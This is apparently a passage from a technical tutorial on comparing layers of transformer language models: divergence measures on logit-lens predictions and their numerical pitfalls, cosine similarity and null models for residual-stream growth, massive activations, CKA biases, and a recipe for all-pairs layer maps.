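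By all three measures, layer 2 is furthest from the final distribution and layer 3 is closest. At layer 2, KL doubles when the final distribution is the first argument but rises by only two-thirds when it is the second, and JS rises by 80%.

Top-token agreement, in the last row, is the same for layers 1 and 3, even though "cat" leads by only 5 percentage points at layer 1 and by 50 at layer 3. A tiny change in the scores could reverse the result at layer 1. Agreement is easy to explain and has no units to confuse, but it depends only on which token comes first.

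The adjacent-layer row is the least reliable guide to when the leading token changes. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 replaces "cat" with "dog" and has a JS of 0.035. The step from layer 3 to layer 4 keeps "cat" as the leading token and has almost the same JS, 0.034. The step from layer 2 to layer 3 restores "cat" and has a JS about four times as large. So neither a small value nor a peak on an adjacent-layer curve is enough to tell whether the leading token changed.

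Such disagreements also affect published findings. One correlation, described in a later section, reversed when KL replaced JS. Plotting top-token agreement beneath a divergence curve is an easy precaution, since it shows which of the curve's rises and falls involve a new top token.

### Zeros and floor values

In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, but computers round sufficiently small numbers to zero, which can make KL infinite. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) gives the general rule that KL is infinite if an outcome has zero probability under the second distribution but not under the first, whereas JS is always finite.

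Suppose an early layer's prediction is (0.5, 0.5, 0), with the zero on "sun". The final layer gives "sun" only 2%, but that makes KL(final ‖ early) infinite. KL(early ‖ final) is 0.62 nats, and JS is 0.12 nats.

A common fix is to replace zeros with a tiny floor value, but the result then depends on the floor. A floor of 10⁻⁶ gives this layer a KL of 0.58 nats, and 10⁻¹⁰ gives 0.76. When many tokens have probabilities near zero, this arbitrary choice can change the height of the whole curve.

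A floor on the probabilities does not always keep KL divergence finite. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* used a smoothing value of 10⁻¹⁰ and still obtained non-finite KL values in the last layers of its larger models, where some predictions had become nearly certain. The researchers dropped those values and compared ranks instead of raw KL values. Since the dropped cases were among the most divergent, the reported late-layer ranks probably understate the increase in divergence.

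A floor of 10⁻¹⁰ can fail in half-precision arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the floor rounds to zero. It is safer to use at least 32-bit precision and compute each log-probability directly from the scores, as the token's score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. This avoids taking the logarithm of a probability that has already rounded to zero.

### Truncating the vocabulary

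A 32-layer model with a vocabulary of 128,256 produces about 4.1 million probabilities for each token of text, so storing them all takes a lot of space. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) therefore kept only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer. To compare a layer with the final one, Hu combined their two lists, gave any missing probability a value of 10⁻⁹, and rescaled each distribution to sum to 1. Hu's KL puts the final layer second, the reverse of the order in the first KL calculation above.

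This procedure can exaggerate a divergence. Suppose a layer gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, and the final layer gives it a probability of one in a million, too low to be in its top 256. The true contribution of "dog" to the KL is 6.6 nats. Replacing the final layer's real probability with the floor of 10⁻⁹ raises that contribution to 10.0 nats before rescaling. Early layers are the most susceptible to this error because their most probable tokens are often missing from the final layer's list.

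Truncation can also hide a divergence. If we keep only "cat" and "dog" from layers 1 and 4 and rescale, KL(layer 4 ‖ layer 1) falls from 0.56 to 0.36 nats, because the calculation no longer includes the difference in their probabilities for "sun". Truncation also lowers the maximum entropy, from 11.8 nats over the full vocabulary of 128,256 tokens to 5.5 nats over 256, so a nearly flat early distribution will look much more concentrated than it is.

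An alternative that needs no floor keeps the tokens that appear on both lists and puts each layer's remaining probability into a single "other" entry. Merging tokens can never increase KL, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. Measures based only on the leading token, such as Hu's settling layers, need neither a floor nor an "other" entry.

### Units and confidence

Many plots don't state the base of the logarithm. Layer 3's KL from the final layer is 0.12 nats or 0.17 bits, so a rule that counts a layer as settled below 0.15 would accept it in nats and reject it in bits. The study of ambiguous words kept sentence pairs whose KL exceeded 0.5 but doesn't give a unit, while Hu states that all logarithms are natural. The JS function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root of the divergence, so layer 2 would score 0.53 instead of 0.28.

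A bigger problem is that KL combines a layer's ranking of the tokens with its confidence. Doubling every score before softmax squares the probabilities and rescales them. At layer 3, this turns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) into (0.907, 0.074, 0.019), which is almost exactly the final distribution. The KL drops from 0.12 to 0.0003 nats, so nearly all of layer 3's divergence was a difference in confidence. At layer 2, where "dog" leads, the same doubling raises the KL from 1.15 to 1.85 nats.

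To check whether a KL curve falls only because the scores grow, one can scale the scores by one multiplier per layer, fitted to minimise the average KL from the final layer over many tokens. The remaining KL reflects differences other than overall confidence.

### Comparing layers over whole texts

The comparisons so far cover one token position at a time, but KL can also compare the probabilities that two models, or two layers, assign to entire texts. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible text, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes the task as difficult.

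*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) introduced a shortcut. It takes a fixed set of 10,000 texts and records the logarithm of the probability that a model gives each one. These 10,000 numbers form the model's log-likelihood vector. For two models p and q, let d(x) be the difference between their entries for text x. The estimate is then

KL(p, q) ≈ ½ · variance of d(x) over the texts

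KL is the average of d over texts drawn from p. Because the probabilities in q sum to 1, the average of e^(−d) over those texts is exactly 1. When d is small, e^(−d) is about 1 − d + d²/2, so the average of d, and therefore KL, is about half the average of d², which is close to half the variance of d. Using the same texts for every model requires the further assumption that both models are good approximations of whatever process produced the texts. The resulting estimate is symmetric in p and q, although true KL is not.

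Longer texts give larger values, so the method divides by the average text length of 972 bytes and reports bits per byte. Using bytes also allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. Each model needs to process the texts only once, and any pair can then be compared with a simple calculation on two vectors.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, extended the method to layers. They applied the logit lens to each layer of 50 popular models and treated the network up to that point as a language model in its own right. The median estimates put the layer results on the same scale as other differences:

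| Comparison | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of models of any type | 2.2 |
| Adjacent layers of one model | 3.0 |

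At face value, moving up one layer changes the prediction more than switching to a randomly chosen model does. The layer values also vary widely (mean 8.1, standard deviation 13), so a few very large steps pull the mean far above the median.

The comparison is only approximate. Kishino and colleagues acknowledge that their shallow-layer readings are noisy, but few tuned lenses are publicly available as an alternative. The estimator also assumes that both distributions fit the texts well, which is reasonable for two finished models but often false for a middle layer under the logit lens.

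Because the estimate is based on variance, it also misses any difference that is the same for every text. If one layer gives every text a log-likelihood exactly 100 nats lower than the next layer does, d is constant and the estimated divergence is zero. Kishino and colleagues found that average log-likelihood increases with depth, but the estimate leaves out this overall improvement and measures only how much the difference varies between texts. At 972 bytes per text, an estimate of 3.0 bits per byte requires d to have a standard deviation of only about 64 nats, or 0.09 bits per byte. A layer that handles code slightly worse than prose could produce that much variation.

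In comparisons with the final layer, the average of d also estimates the KL from the final layer to the earlier one, provided the full model fits the texts well. A large gap between that average and half the variance means that the approximation is inaccurate.

The results are more useful for comparing the profiles of models measured in the same way. In Llama-2-7B, the estimates are 0.61 bits per byte between layers 1 and 2, 1.6 between layers 16 and 17, and 1.3 between layers 31 and 32. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the estimates for the same steps rise from 2.4 to 5.7 to 8.6. Kishino and colleagues also compared ten 32-layer models from each of the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families and found similar profiles within each family. The choice of texts seems to matter little, at least within one corpus. For training checkpoints of Pythia 410M, KL values from a fresh sample of 10,000 texts had a correlation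 of 0.99 with the originals. The researchers did not test texts from other domains.

The shortcut is rarely necessary within a single model. All the layers share one vocabulary, so a researcher can compute KL or JS exactly at every position and average the results. The log-likelihood vectors are most useful for comparing layers of models with different tokenizers, where the token-by-token formulas don't apply.

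## Comparing the hidden vectors directly

Comparing hidden states directly requires no readout. But each layer adds its output to the same running sum, so states from different layers share many of the same terms, and some of their similarity comes from this overlap alone.

### Angle and relative size

The cosine similarity of two hidden states h and h′ is

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

The dot product h · h′ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and |h| is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Cosine doesn't depend on the length of either vector. That is often reasonable, since the next layer takes a normalised copy of the state as input, so the state's length barely affects what that layer computes.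 But length still matters later, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

Angular distance converts the cosine into an angle and usually expresses it as a fraction of a half turn:

d(h, h′) = arccos(cos(h, h′)) / π

Angular distance also ignores length, but it spreads out cosine values near 1, where most comparisons between neighbouring layers fall. Cosines of 0.98 and 0.995 look the same on most heatmaps, yet the angles are 11.5 and 5.7 degrees. Angular distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, unlike the common alternative 1 − cos. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, 1 − cos is 0.29 for each 45-degree step but 1 between the first and third vectors. The corresponding angular distances are 0.25 for each step and 0.5 between the first and third.

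To bring length back in, we can measure the relative size of the update u that a layer adds:

r = |u| / |h|

In the toy model from the first section, the updates that turned the state by 45 and 62 degrees were 1.0 and 1.9 times the size of the state. Real updates are usually much smaller relative to the state, which makes the cosine hard to interpret.

### High cosines from small updates

Suppose the update has relative size r and makes an angle a with the state h. Then h · u = r|h|² cos a, which gives

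h · (h + u) = |h|² (1 + r cos a)

|h + u|² = |h|² (1 + 2r cos a + r²)

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths cancels |h| and leaves the cosine between neighbouring layers:

cos(h, h + u) = (1 + r cos a) / √(1 + 2r cos a + r²)

With r = 0.2 and a right angle, the cosine is 1/√1.04, or about 0.98. The direction of the update hardly matters, because when r is below 1 the cosine can't fall below √(1 − r²), which for r = 0.2 is also about 0.98. A layer whose updates are a fifth as long as the stream will therefore look almost identical to its neighbour by cosine similarity, whatever it computes.

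A high cosine does not imply a small update either. An update as long as the state, at an angle of 22.6 degrees to it, also gives a cosine of 0.98, but it nearly doubles the state's length. The right-angled update with r = 0.2 lengthens the state by only 2%. Plotting r and a is therefore more informative than plotting the cosine alone.

A tiny turn can also be enough to change the prediction. In the toy model, take the state (2, 1.8, 8), where "cat" leads "dog" by 0.2. Adding (−0.5, 0.5, 0) puts "dog" ahead by 0.8, but the cosine between the two states is above 0.99 because the large third number, which the unembedding ignores, has not moved. (A later section looks at how the features inside a state can turn over while the cosine stays high.)

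Small turns also add up. If each of 32 layers adds an update with r = 0.2 at right angles to everything before it, the cosine between adjacent layers is always about 0.98, but the cosine between the start and the end is that value raised to the 32nd power, or about 0.53, which is an angle of 58 degrees.

### What a map of unrelated layers looks like

Since addition alone produces similarity, we need a null model that shows what pattern would appear if the layers were unrelated. We assume that every layer adds a vector of the same length s, unrelated to all the others, and we leave out the embedding for simplicity. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are almost exactly at right angles (in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016), so we can treat the dot products between updates as zero.

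After l layers the state is a sum of l such vectors, and its length is s√l. The state after a later layer m contains the same l vectors and m − l new ones, so the dot product of the two states is just l·s². The cosine is then

l·s² / (s√l · s√m) = √(l/m)

Under the null model, the cosine is 0.71 for layers 4 and 8 and 0.94 for layers 28 and 32. The layers in each pair are four apart, and the layers between them add unrelated material. The later pair has a higher cosine only because its two running sums have a larger proportion of their content in common. An all-pairs map of this model would therefore have a bright corner at the late end, even though no two layers add related material. This helps explain why the mechanism in *Delta Attention Residuals*, described in the first section, barely distinguished between running sums deep in a 28-layer model. The last two of those sums would have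 a cosine of 0.98 under the null model.

Equal lengths aren't essential to the argument. If all the later updates are at right angles to h(l), the dot product of h(l) and h(m) is |h(l)|², and the cosine is the ratio of the two lengths:

cos(h(l), h(m)) = |h(l)| / |h(m)|

This matters because real streams often grow faster than s√l. In GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer GPT-2, the hidden state's length grows exponentially through most of the network, by an average of about 4.5% per layer. The first position, which behaves differently, is excluded from that figure. At this rate the length doubles about every 16 layers, and the null cosine becomes 1.045 to the power −(m − l), which depends only on how far apart the layers are:

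| Layers compared | Equal-length updates | Stream growing 4.5% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 28 and 29 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 28 and 32 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 4 and 32 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

If the hidden vectors grow exponentially with depth, the bright corner disappears, leaving a band of even width along the diagonal. A late bright corner would therefore be surprising in a model whose vectors kept growing at this rate, but not in one whose layers all add about the same amount.

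One possible explanation for the residual stream's exponential growth is normalisation. Each layer receives only a normalised copy of the state, so it would have to estimate the original length to subtract earlier material exactly. It is easier to write new material at a slightly larger scale, so that the old material shrinks in proportion. Some of the growth seems to be built into GPT-2 XL's weights. When researchers fed random vectors of a standard size to its MLPs, output size grew across layers 30 to 43 at about the same rate as in a normal run. However, the outputs were much larger than normal, so random vectors are a poor substitute for real states, and the cause of the growth is only partly understood.

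The right-angle assumption is also only approximate in that model. An update at right angles to the stream would need r = 0.30 to produce 4.5% growth, but an update pointing along the stream would need only r = 0.045. The measured outputs of the attention and MLP blocks are too small to produce the observed growth at right angles, so they must point partly along the existing stream. Adjacent cosines should therefore be somewhat above the 0.96 in the table.

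A researcher doesn't need to assume any growth law to use this baseline. It is enough to record the lengths at each token, plot |h(l)| / |h(m)| as a second map, and compare it with the measured cosines. If U is the sum of all the updates between layers l and m, then exactly

cos(h(l), h(m)) = (|h(l)| / |h(m)|) · (1 + h(l) · U / |h(l)|²)

If the cosine is above the ratio, the later updates on balance reinforce h(l). If it is below, they partly cancel h(l). In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream gets shorter over part of its depth. The ratio is then above 1, and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the later updates must partly cancel h(l).

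### Measurements in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model with 4,096-dimensional states. They used only the last token of each of 1,000 passages from Wikipedia articles. They recorded the state twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP, so their curves have 64 points instead of 32.

The states grew with depth, and most entries kept their sign. The cosine between successive states rose, as did the correlation of each entry with its value at the next point, which was already above 0.8 in the earliest layers. The length of the difference between successive states stayed roughly constant at first and then increased, most steeply in the last third of the model.

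The steps get longer while the states become more alike. This is possible because, in the formula for neighbouring layers, cosine depends on the size of a step relative to the state, so it can rise if the state grows faster than the steps. The null model with equal-length updates already predicts a rising curve, since √(l/(l+1)) goes from 0.71 between layers 1 and 2 to 0.98 between layers 31 and 32. Fernando and Guitchounts compared some of their other results with shuffled controls, but did not compare the cosines with a baseline built from the lengths. The rise therefore isn't evidence that later layers do less, or that they do similar work.

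They also compared the two kinds of step. They call the step from before attention to before the MLP "within-layer", and the step from there to the next layer's attention "cross-layer". These names are a little confusing, because both steps belong to a single layer. The first adds the attention output and the second adds the MLP output. The attention steps had higher cosines and smaller differences throughout, so the MLPs moved the stream further. The accumulated sum is less likely to explain this result, because the steps are at almost the same depth and it affects both about equally. The result does not show that attention matters less to the prediction, because a small update can carry the information that decides it.

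Measuring twice per layer also raises the cosines. An update with r = 0.2 at a right angle to the existing vector gives a cosine of 0.98 across the whole layer. If attention and the MLP each contributed half of the update's squared length, at right angles to each other, each would give a cosine of about 0.99. Curves from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies measure at the same points. Fernando and Guitchounts mention similar preliminary results for Google's Gemma 2, but the detailed evidence is for one model and one token position.

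### A few dimensions can dominate the cosine

Cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so we can ask how much each dimension contributes:

contribution of dimension i = h_i · h′_i / (|h| |h′|)

Suppose one entry is 100 in both states, and the remaining thousands of entries form vectors of length 50 that are unrelated between the two layers. The cosine is 10,000/12,500 = 0.8, which comes entirely from that one entry.

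Something close to this happens in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed these contributions for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens at the same layer. In two of XLNet's late layers, one dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the leading dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

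The dominant dimensions also determined which pairs looked similar. After the researchers removed the top three dimensions from GPT-2's final layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. In BERT's next-to-last layer, the new cosines explained only 5% after a single dimension was removed. In both models' embedding layers, they still explained more than 99%, so the problem develops with depth.

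To test how much each dimension influenced the models' outputs, Timkey and van Schijndel set each one to zero in turn and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. The dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that changed the predictions most, although the mismatch was less severe in BERT's final layer. The dimensions that dominated the cosine correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation.

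All of this concerns different tokens at one layer, but the same formula applies to one token at two layers. A dimension with a large, steady value in both layers raises the cosine between the token's two vectors, and a dimension that is large in only one layer lowers it. The size of the effect has to be measured for each pair of layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension at each layer by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between words then matched human judgments of similarity more closely, and the apparent decline in quality in the late layers disappeared. Standardisation slightly changes what a comparison between layers measures, because it removes whatever a layer adds to every token and gives rarely used dimensions as much weight as heavily used ones. It is best to show the raw and standardised curves together,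 and to assume that a feature appearing only in the raw curve comes from a few dimensions until shown otherwise.

### The first token

The start of the text needs separate treatment. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of entries reach enormous values at a few positions, nearly always including the first. In their LLaMA2-7B example, the largest entry is 2,622 and the median magnitude is 0.2. The enormous values in this model occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2, in two fixed dimensions, and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

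A massive activation is a single entry at one position, unlike the dominant dimensions above, which tend to be large at most tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B with unusually large values across many tokens, and none of them was among the two that carry massive activations.

The state at the first position also hardly depends on the text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tracked its length in Llama-3.2-3B over eight prompts, each beginning with the model's standard start marker. The length did not vary between prompts. It rose from 1.1 at the embedding to about 594 at layer 5, and was about the same at layer 20. At the same layer, states at later positions were about one-fourteenth as long. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the jump in length to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, which adds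 no start marker. From there through the middle layers, the first token's state kept nearly the same length and direction, even when the opening words differed.

In a per-token cosine map averaged over a 100-token passage, the first position has only 1% of the weight, so its near-perfect similarity across layers barely affects the average. It distorts the result much more in methods that pool the states before comparing them. A state 14 times as long as the others has 196 times their squared length, so in a 100-token passage it would make up about two-thirds of the total squared length.

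The simplest remedy is to leave out the first position. In some models that isn't enough, since Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at commas and at words such as "and" and "of". A safer rule is to plot the length of every state and exclude the few that are far longer than the rest. The excluded states can still matter to the model. Setting four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages made almost no difference. They seem to act as constants that the model relies on, which is a good reason to leave them out of a comparison meant to show how layers process different texts.

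### Linear CKA

Cosine similarity compares one token's state at two layers, so a rotation of the coordinates between those layers will make the states look different. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs each layer places close together and which far apart, which a rotation doesn't change.

Run n inputs through the model, and put their states at one layer into the rows of a matrix X and their states at another layer into the rows of Y. Subtract each column's mean. The matrix XXᵀ (X multiplied by its own transpose) then contains the dot product of every input with every other input at the first layer, and YYᵀ contains the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables of numbers, treated as long vectors. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write it in an equivalent form that is quicker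 to compute when there are more inputs than dimensions:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Rotating all the states at a layer, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change CKA. Neither does adding the same vector to all of them, because CKA centres the states first. In the toy model from the section on readouts, a later layer turned (0, 0, 6) into (0, 6, 0). The cosine between those two states is 0, but if the layer swaps the second and third numbers for every input, CKA is 1. The logit lens gives different predictions for the two states, so a CKA of 1 doesn't mean that two layers support the same prediction.

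Stretching some directions more than others changes the CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues defend this property by proving that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs. Such a measure would be useless for comparing layers with 4,096 dimensions on 1,000 texts.

CKA offers no escape from the additive null model. Suppose that each layer's updates occupy their own separate directions, so that the table of dot products after l layers is the sum of l tables, one for each layer's updates. Suppose also that these tables all have the same norm and that every pair has the same cosine c. Then

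CKA(l, m) = √(l/m) · √((1 + (m−1)c) / (1 + (l−1)c))

Two tables of this kind can't have a negative cosine, so the result is never below √(l/m). With c = 0.2, the result is 0.87 for layers 4 and 8 and 0.99 for layers 28 and 32, so the bright late corner is brighter than in the cosine map.

### When a few inputs make the pattern

Users of CKA often look for blocks of similar layers. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) investigated where such blocks come from in large image-recognition networks. In the layers inside a block, a few images produced far larger activations than the rest, all in similar directions. These images shared a simple feature, such as a blue background. A network trained from a different random starting point might respond this way to white backgrounds instead.

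Nguyen and colleagues then recomputed the maps without the 10% of images that had the most extreme values. The blocks vanished in all three networks they tested, and in one of them removing 1% of the images was enough. The blocks reflected a real property of the networks, but one that involved only a small minority of the inputs, so they were poor evidence of how the layers treated the rest.

These were convolutional networks, but in language models the first token of a text also has great length and a fixed direction across many layers, and CKA exaggerates length more than cosine does. CKA compares squared dot products, so a state 14 times as long as its neighbours contributes 14⁴, or about 38,000, times as much as they do through its dot product with itself. A CKA map of LLaMA2-7B over all token positions could therefore show a block from layer 2 to layer 30 only because the massive activations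 persist between those layers.

Using only the last token's state from each text largely avoids this. Averaging all of a text's states is riskier because the first token's large constant vector makes up a bigger share of the average in a short text than in a long one. CKA may then partly measure how similarly the two layers' averages vary with text length.

An extreme input can also make similar layers look different. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that, when there are many inputs, moving one point far enough away in one of two otherwise identical sets of states brings CKA close to zero. They also moved a class of images away from the others in a direction that left a simple classifier's boundaries intact. CKA quickly fell towards zero, although the same classifier still sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy.

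In another experiment, they retrained a small image network to produce CKA maps of their choice while keeping its outputs the same. One map showed the first and last layers as highly similar, and others were shaped like a Christmas tree and a sword. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. A CKA map can therefore change drastically while the network's behaviour hardly changes. Ordinary training doesn't aim at a particular map, so this experiment is no reason to dismiss every CKA result.

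Part of the cause is the way CKA weights directions. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a direction's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance. In a related measure, normalised Bures similarity, the influence grows only in proportion to the variance. The arccosine of that measure is the angular Procrustes distance, which is the angle left between two sets of states after one is rotated to fit the other as well as possible. This distance is a useful check on CKA when a few directions carry most of the variance. Davari and colleagues also advise using several measures rather than CKA alone.

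### Too few inputs

CKA has a separate problem with small samples. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the standard formula approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more dimensions than inputs. For two layers with P dimensions each and N inputs, the approximation they cite simplifies to

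CKA of unrelated noise ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 0.98 for 100 inputs, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000. Hidden states vary mainly in far fewer directions than random noise does, so the error should be lower in practice. But a CKA of 0.8 from a few hundred prompts may still mean very little.

The cause is the diagonal of the tables of dot products, where each entry is an input's dot product with itself. These entries are always positive and, with many dimensions, much larger than the other entries, so two unrelated layers will have similar-looking tables. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this, and its values can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on image networks and brain recordings. After they shuffled the inputs for one of the two sides, the debiased version correctly gave zero, while the standard version hardly changed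 for real recordings.

The same shuffle can serve as a control for a pair of layers. Shuffling the inputs at only one layer and recomputing the similarity takes little compute, and any similarity that remains can't come from the two layers treating the same inputs alike. However, debiasing does not solve the problem of dominant inputs. Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator, and their blocks still appeared. Debiasing also leaves some sampling error, because CKA divides by two quantities that also have to be estimated. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) found that the variance of CKA estimates changed with sample size in markedly different ways across settings. A range from repeated samples of texts is therefore more trustworthy than a single value.

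### Models without a single stream

In models with Attention Residuals, such as Kimi K3, the input to layer l is a weighted combination of earlier outputs:

x(l) = w(l,1) · v(1) + w(l,2) · v(2) + …

Here v(k) is the output of layer k. The weights w(l,k) differ for each reading layer l, so the formula in terms of r and a no longer applies.

We can still work out a null model by assuming that the outputs are unrelated and equally long. The cosine between the inputs to two layers then equals the cosine between their lists of weights. If each layer weights all its available outputs equally, this cosine is again √(l/m). But suppose layer 9 divides its weight equally between outputs 1 and 8, and layer 10 divides its weight equally between outputs 2 and 8. Their inputs then have a cosine of 0.5 whatever layer 9 computes, because layer 10 gives no weight to layer 9's output. Similarly, two distant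 layers with the same weights would have identical inputs, whatever the layers between them computed.

For such models, it makes more sense to compare the separate outputs v(k) and show the weights beside them. A comparison of the inputs x(l) should use a baseline computed from the cosines between the weights, not from the ratio of lengths. If the weights depend on the token, the baseline has to be computed for each token.

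In DeepSeek-V4, the result also depends on how the parallel vectors are combined before they are compared. Suppose a layer only swaps two unrelated vectors of equal length. If we join the two end to end, the cosine between the joined vectors before and after the layer is 0, although no information has changed. CKA on the joined vectors is 1, because a swap is a kind of rotation. The cosine between the sums of the two vectors is also 1, but adding the vectors loses any difference between them, so a layer that moved material from one to the other would appear to do nothing. We could instead compare the blended vector that each layer reads, but the blend can change from layer to layer even when the parallel vectors stay the same.

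## Building and reading a map of all layer pairs

An all-pairs map can show whether a group of consecutive layers resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the network. Several studies report such groups, usually three, and give them names such as "encoding" or "specialisation". The number of groups and their boundaries depend partly on how researchers build the map.

### The recipe

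1. Choose the texts and a rule for token positions, such as the last token of each text or every token after the first.
2. Record the hidden state at the same point in every layer, for instance just after the layer has added its update.
3. For each token, compute the chosen measure for every pair of layers.
4. Average each cell over the tokens of a text, then over texts.
5. Report how much each cell varies from text to text.

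A 32-layer model has 33 states, counting the embedding, and therefore 528 pairs. A symmetric measure gives the same values on both sides of the map's diagonal, so one half is spare. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the spare half for a second measure, with linear CKA above the diagonal and cosine similarity below. The model in that paper, TabPFN-3, is a 24-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables of data instead of text. KL divergence depends on the order of the two states, so each half of the map can hold one direction. CKA gives one value for a whole set of inputs, so it merges the third and fourth steps.

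The choice of texts can change what the map shows. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared Google's Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On ordinary web text, matching layers of the two models were similar at every depth. On prompts that test instruction-following, the late layers were much less alike, so a map made only from web text would have missed the main effect of the tuning.

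The second step can go wrong with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many of these studies use. The library returns a list of hidden states, but for GPT-2 and Llama the last one has already gone through the final normalisation, which rescales each dimension by a learned weight and so changes the vector's direction. The last row and column of the map then show a drop in similarity that is partly due to the normalisation. Recording the last state before the normalisation avoids this.

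The natural unit for estimating the spread is the passage, because tokens from one passage share a topic and much of their context. A set of 100 passages of 500 tokens each is therefore closer to 100 independent observations than to 50,000. A simple method is the bootstrap, which draws 100 passages at random from the 100, allowing repeats, rebuilds the map, and does this a few hundred times. If the study claims a border between groups of layers, it should also find the border on each rebuilt map, to give the border a range.

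### What averaging can do to a map

Averaging the states or predictions at each layer before comparing layers saves work, but it can give a completely different result from comparing the layers at each token and then averaging. For predictions, averaging first can lower a KL or JS divergence but never raise it. Suppose that at one layer half the tokens have the prediction "cat" 0.9, "dog" 0.1, and the other half have the reverse, and that a later layer swaps the two probabilities at every token. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats at each token, so the average is also 1.76. But the average prediction is 0.5 for each word at both layers, so the divergence between the averages is zero.

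Averaging states over tokens can raise the cosine similarity between two layers, and the increase can depend on the length of the text. Suppose every token's state is the sum of a shared constant vector of length 1 and an individual vector of length 2, and that a layer keeps the constant but replaces each individual vector with an unrelated one of the same length. The cosine for each token is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. When we average T tokens, the constant stays the same while the individual vectors mostly cancel, so the cosine between the averages is 1/(1 + 4/T). That is 0.56 for a text of 5 tokens and 0.79 for a text of 15, although the layer does the same thing to every token in both.

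Averaging can also lower the cosine. For example, a layer might change two tokens' states from (10, 1) and (−10, 1) to (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Each token's cosine is 0.98, but the average state changes from (0, 1) to (0, −1), which gives a cosine of −1.

Averaging the divergences, as in the recipe, avoids these errors but can still hide differences between tokens. For example, half the tokens in a 32-layer model might change once, at layer 8, and the other half once, at layer 24. Suppose that a token's states have a cosine of 0.2 across its change and 1 otherwise. The average map then has three blocks, layers 1–7, 8–23 and 24–32, even though each token has only two phases. Neighbouring blocks have a cosine of 0.6, and the first and last blocks have a cosine of 0.2.

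The standard deviation of the values in a cell can show that their average combines very different tokens. For example, if half the tokens have a value of 0.2 and half have a value of 1, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Separate maps for different kinds of token, such as punctuation, common words and names, would show which kinds change between which layers.

### Where the borders come from

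Many researchers find blocks by looking at the heatmap, but the blocks they see depend on the colour scale. The difference between 0.92 and 0.97 is hard to see on a scale from 0 to 1 but easy to see on one from 0.9 to 1.

Others divide the network at fixed fractions of its depth. This makes it easy to compare models with different numbers of layers, but it produces a value for each part even if the curve has no abrupt change at the borders. For example, suppose we divide 32 layers at one-quarter and three-quarters of the depth. Under the previous section's null model of unrelated, equally long updates, the cosine between neighbouring layers rises smoothly across both borders, yet its averages in the three parts are 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98.

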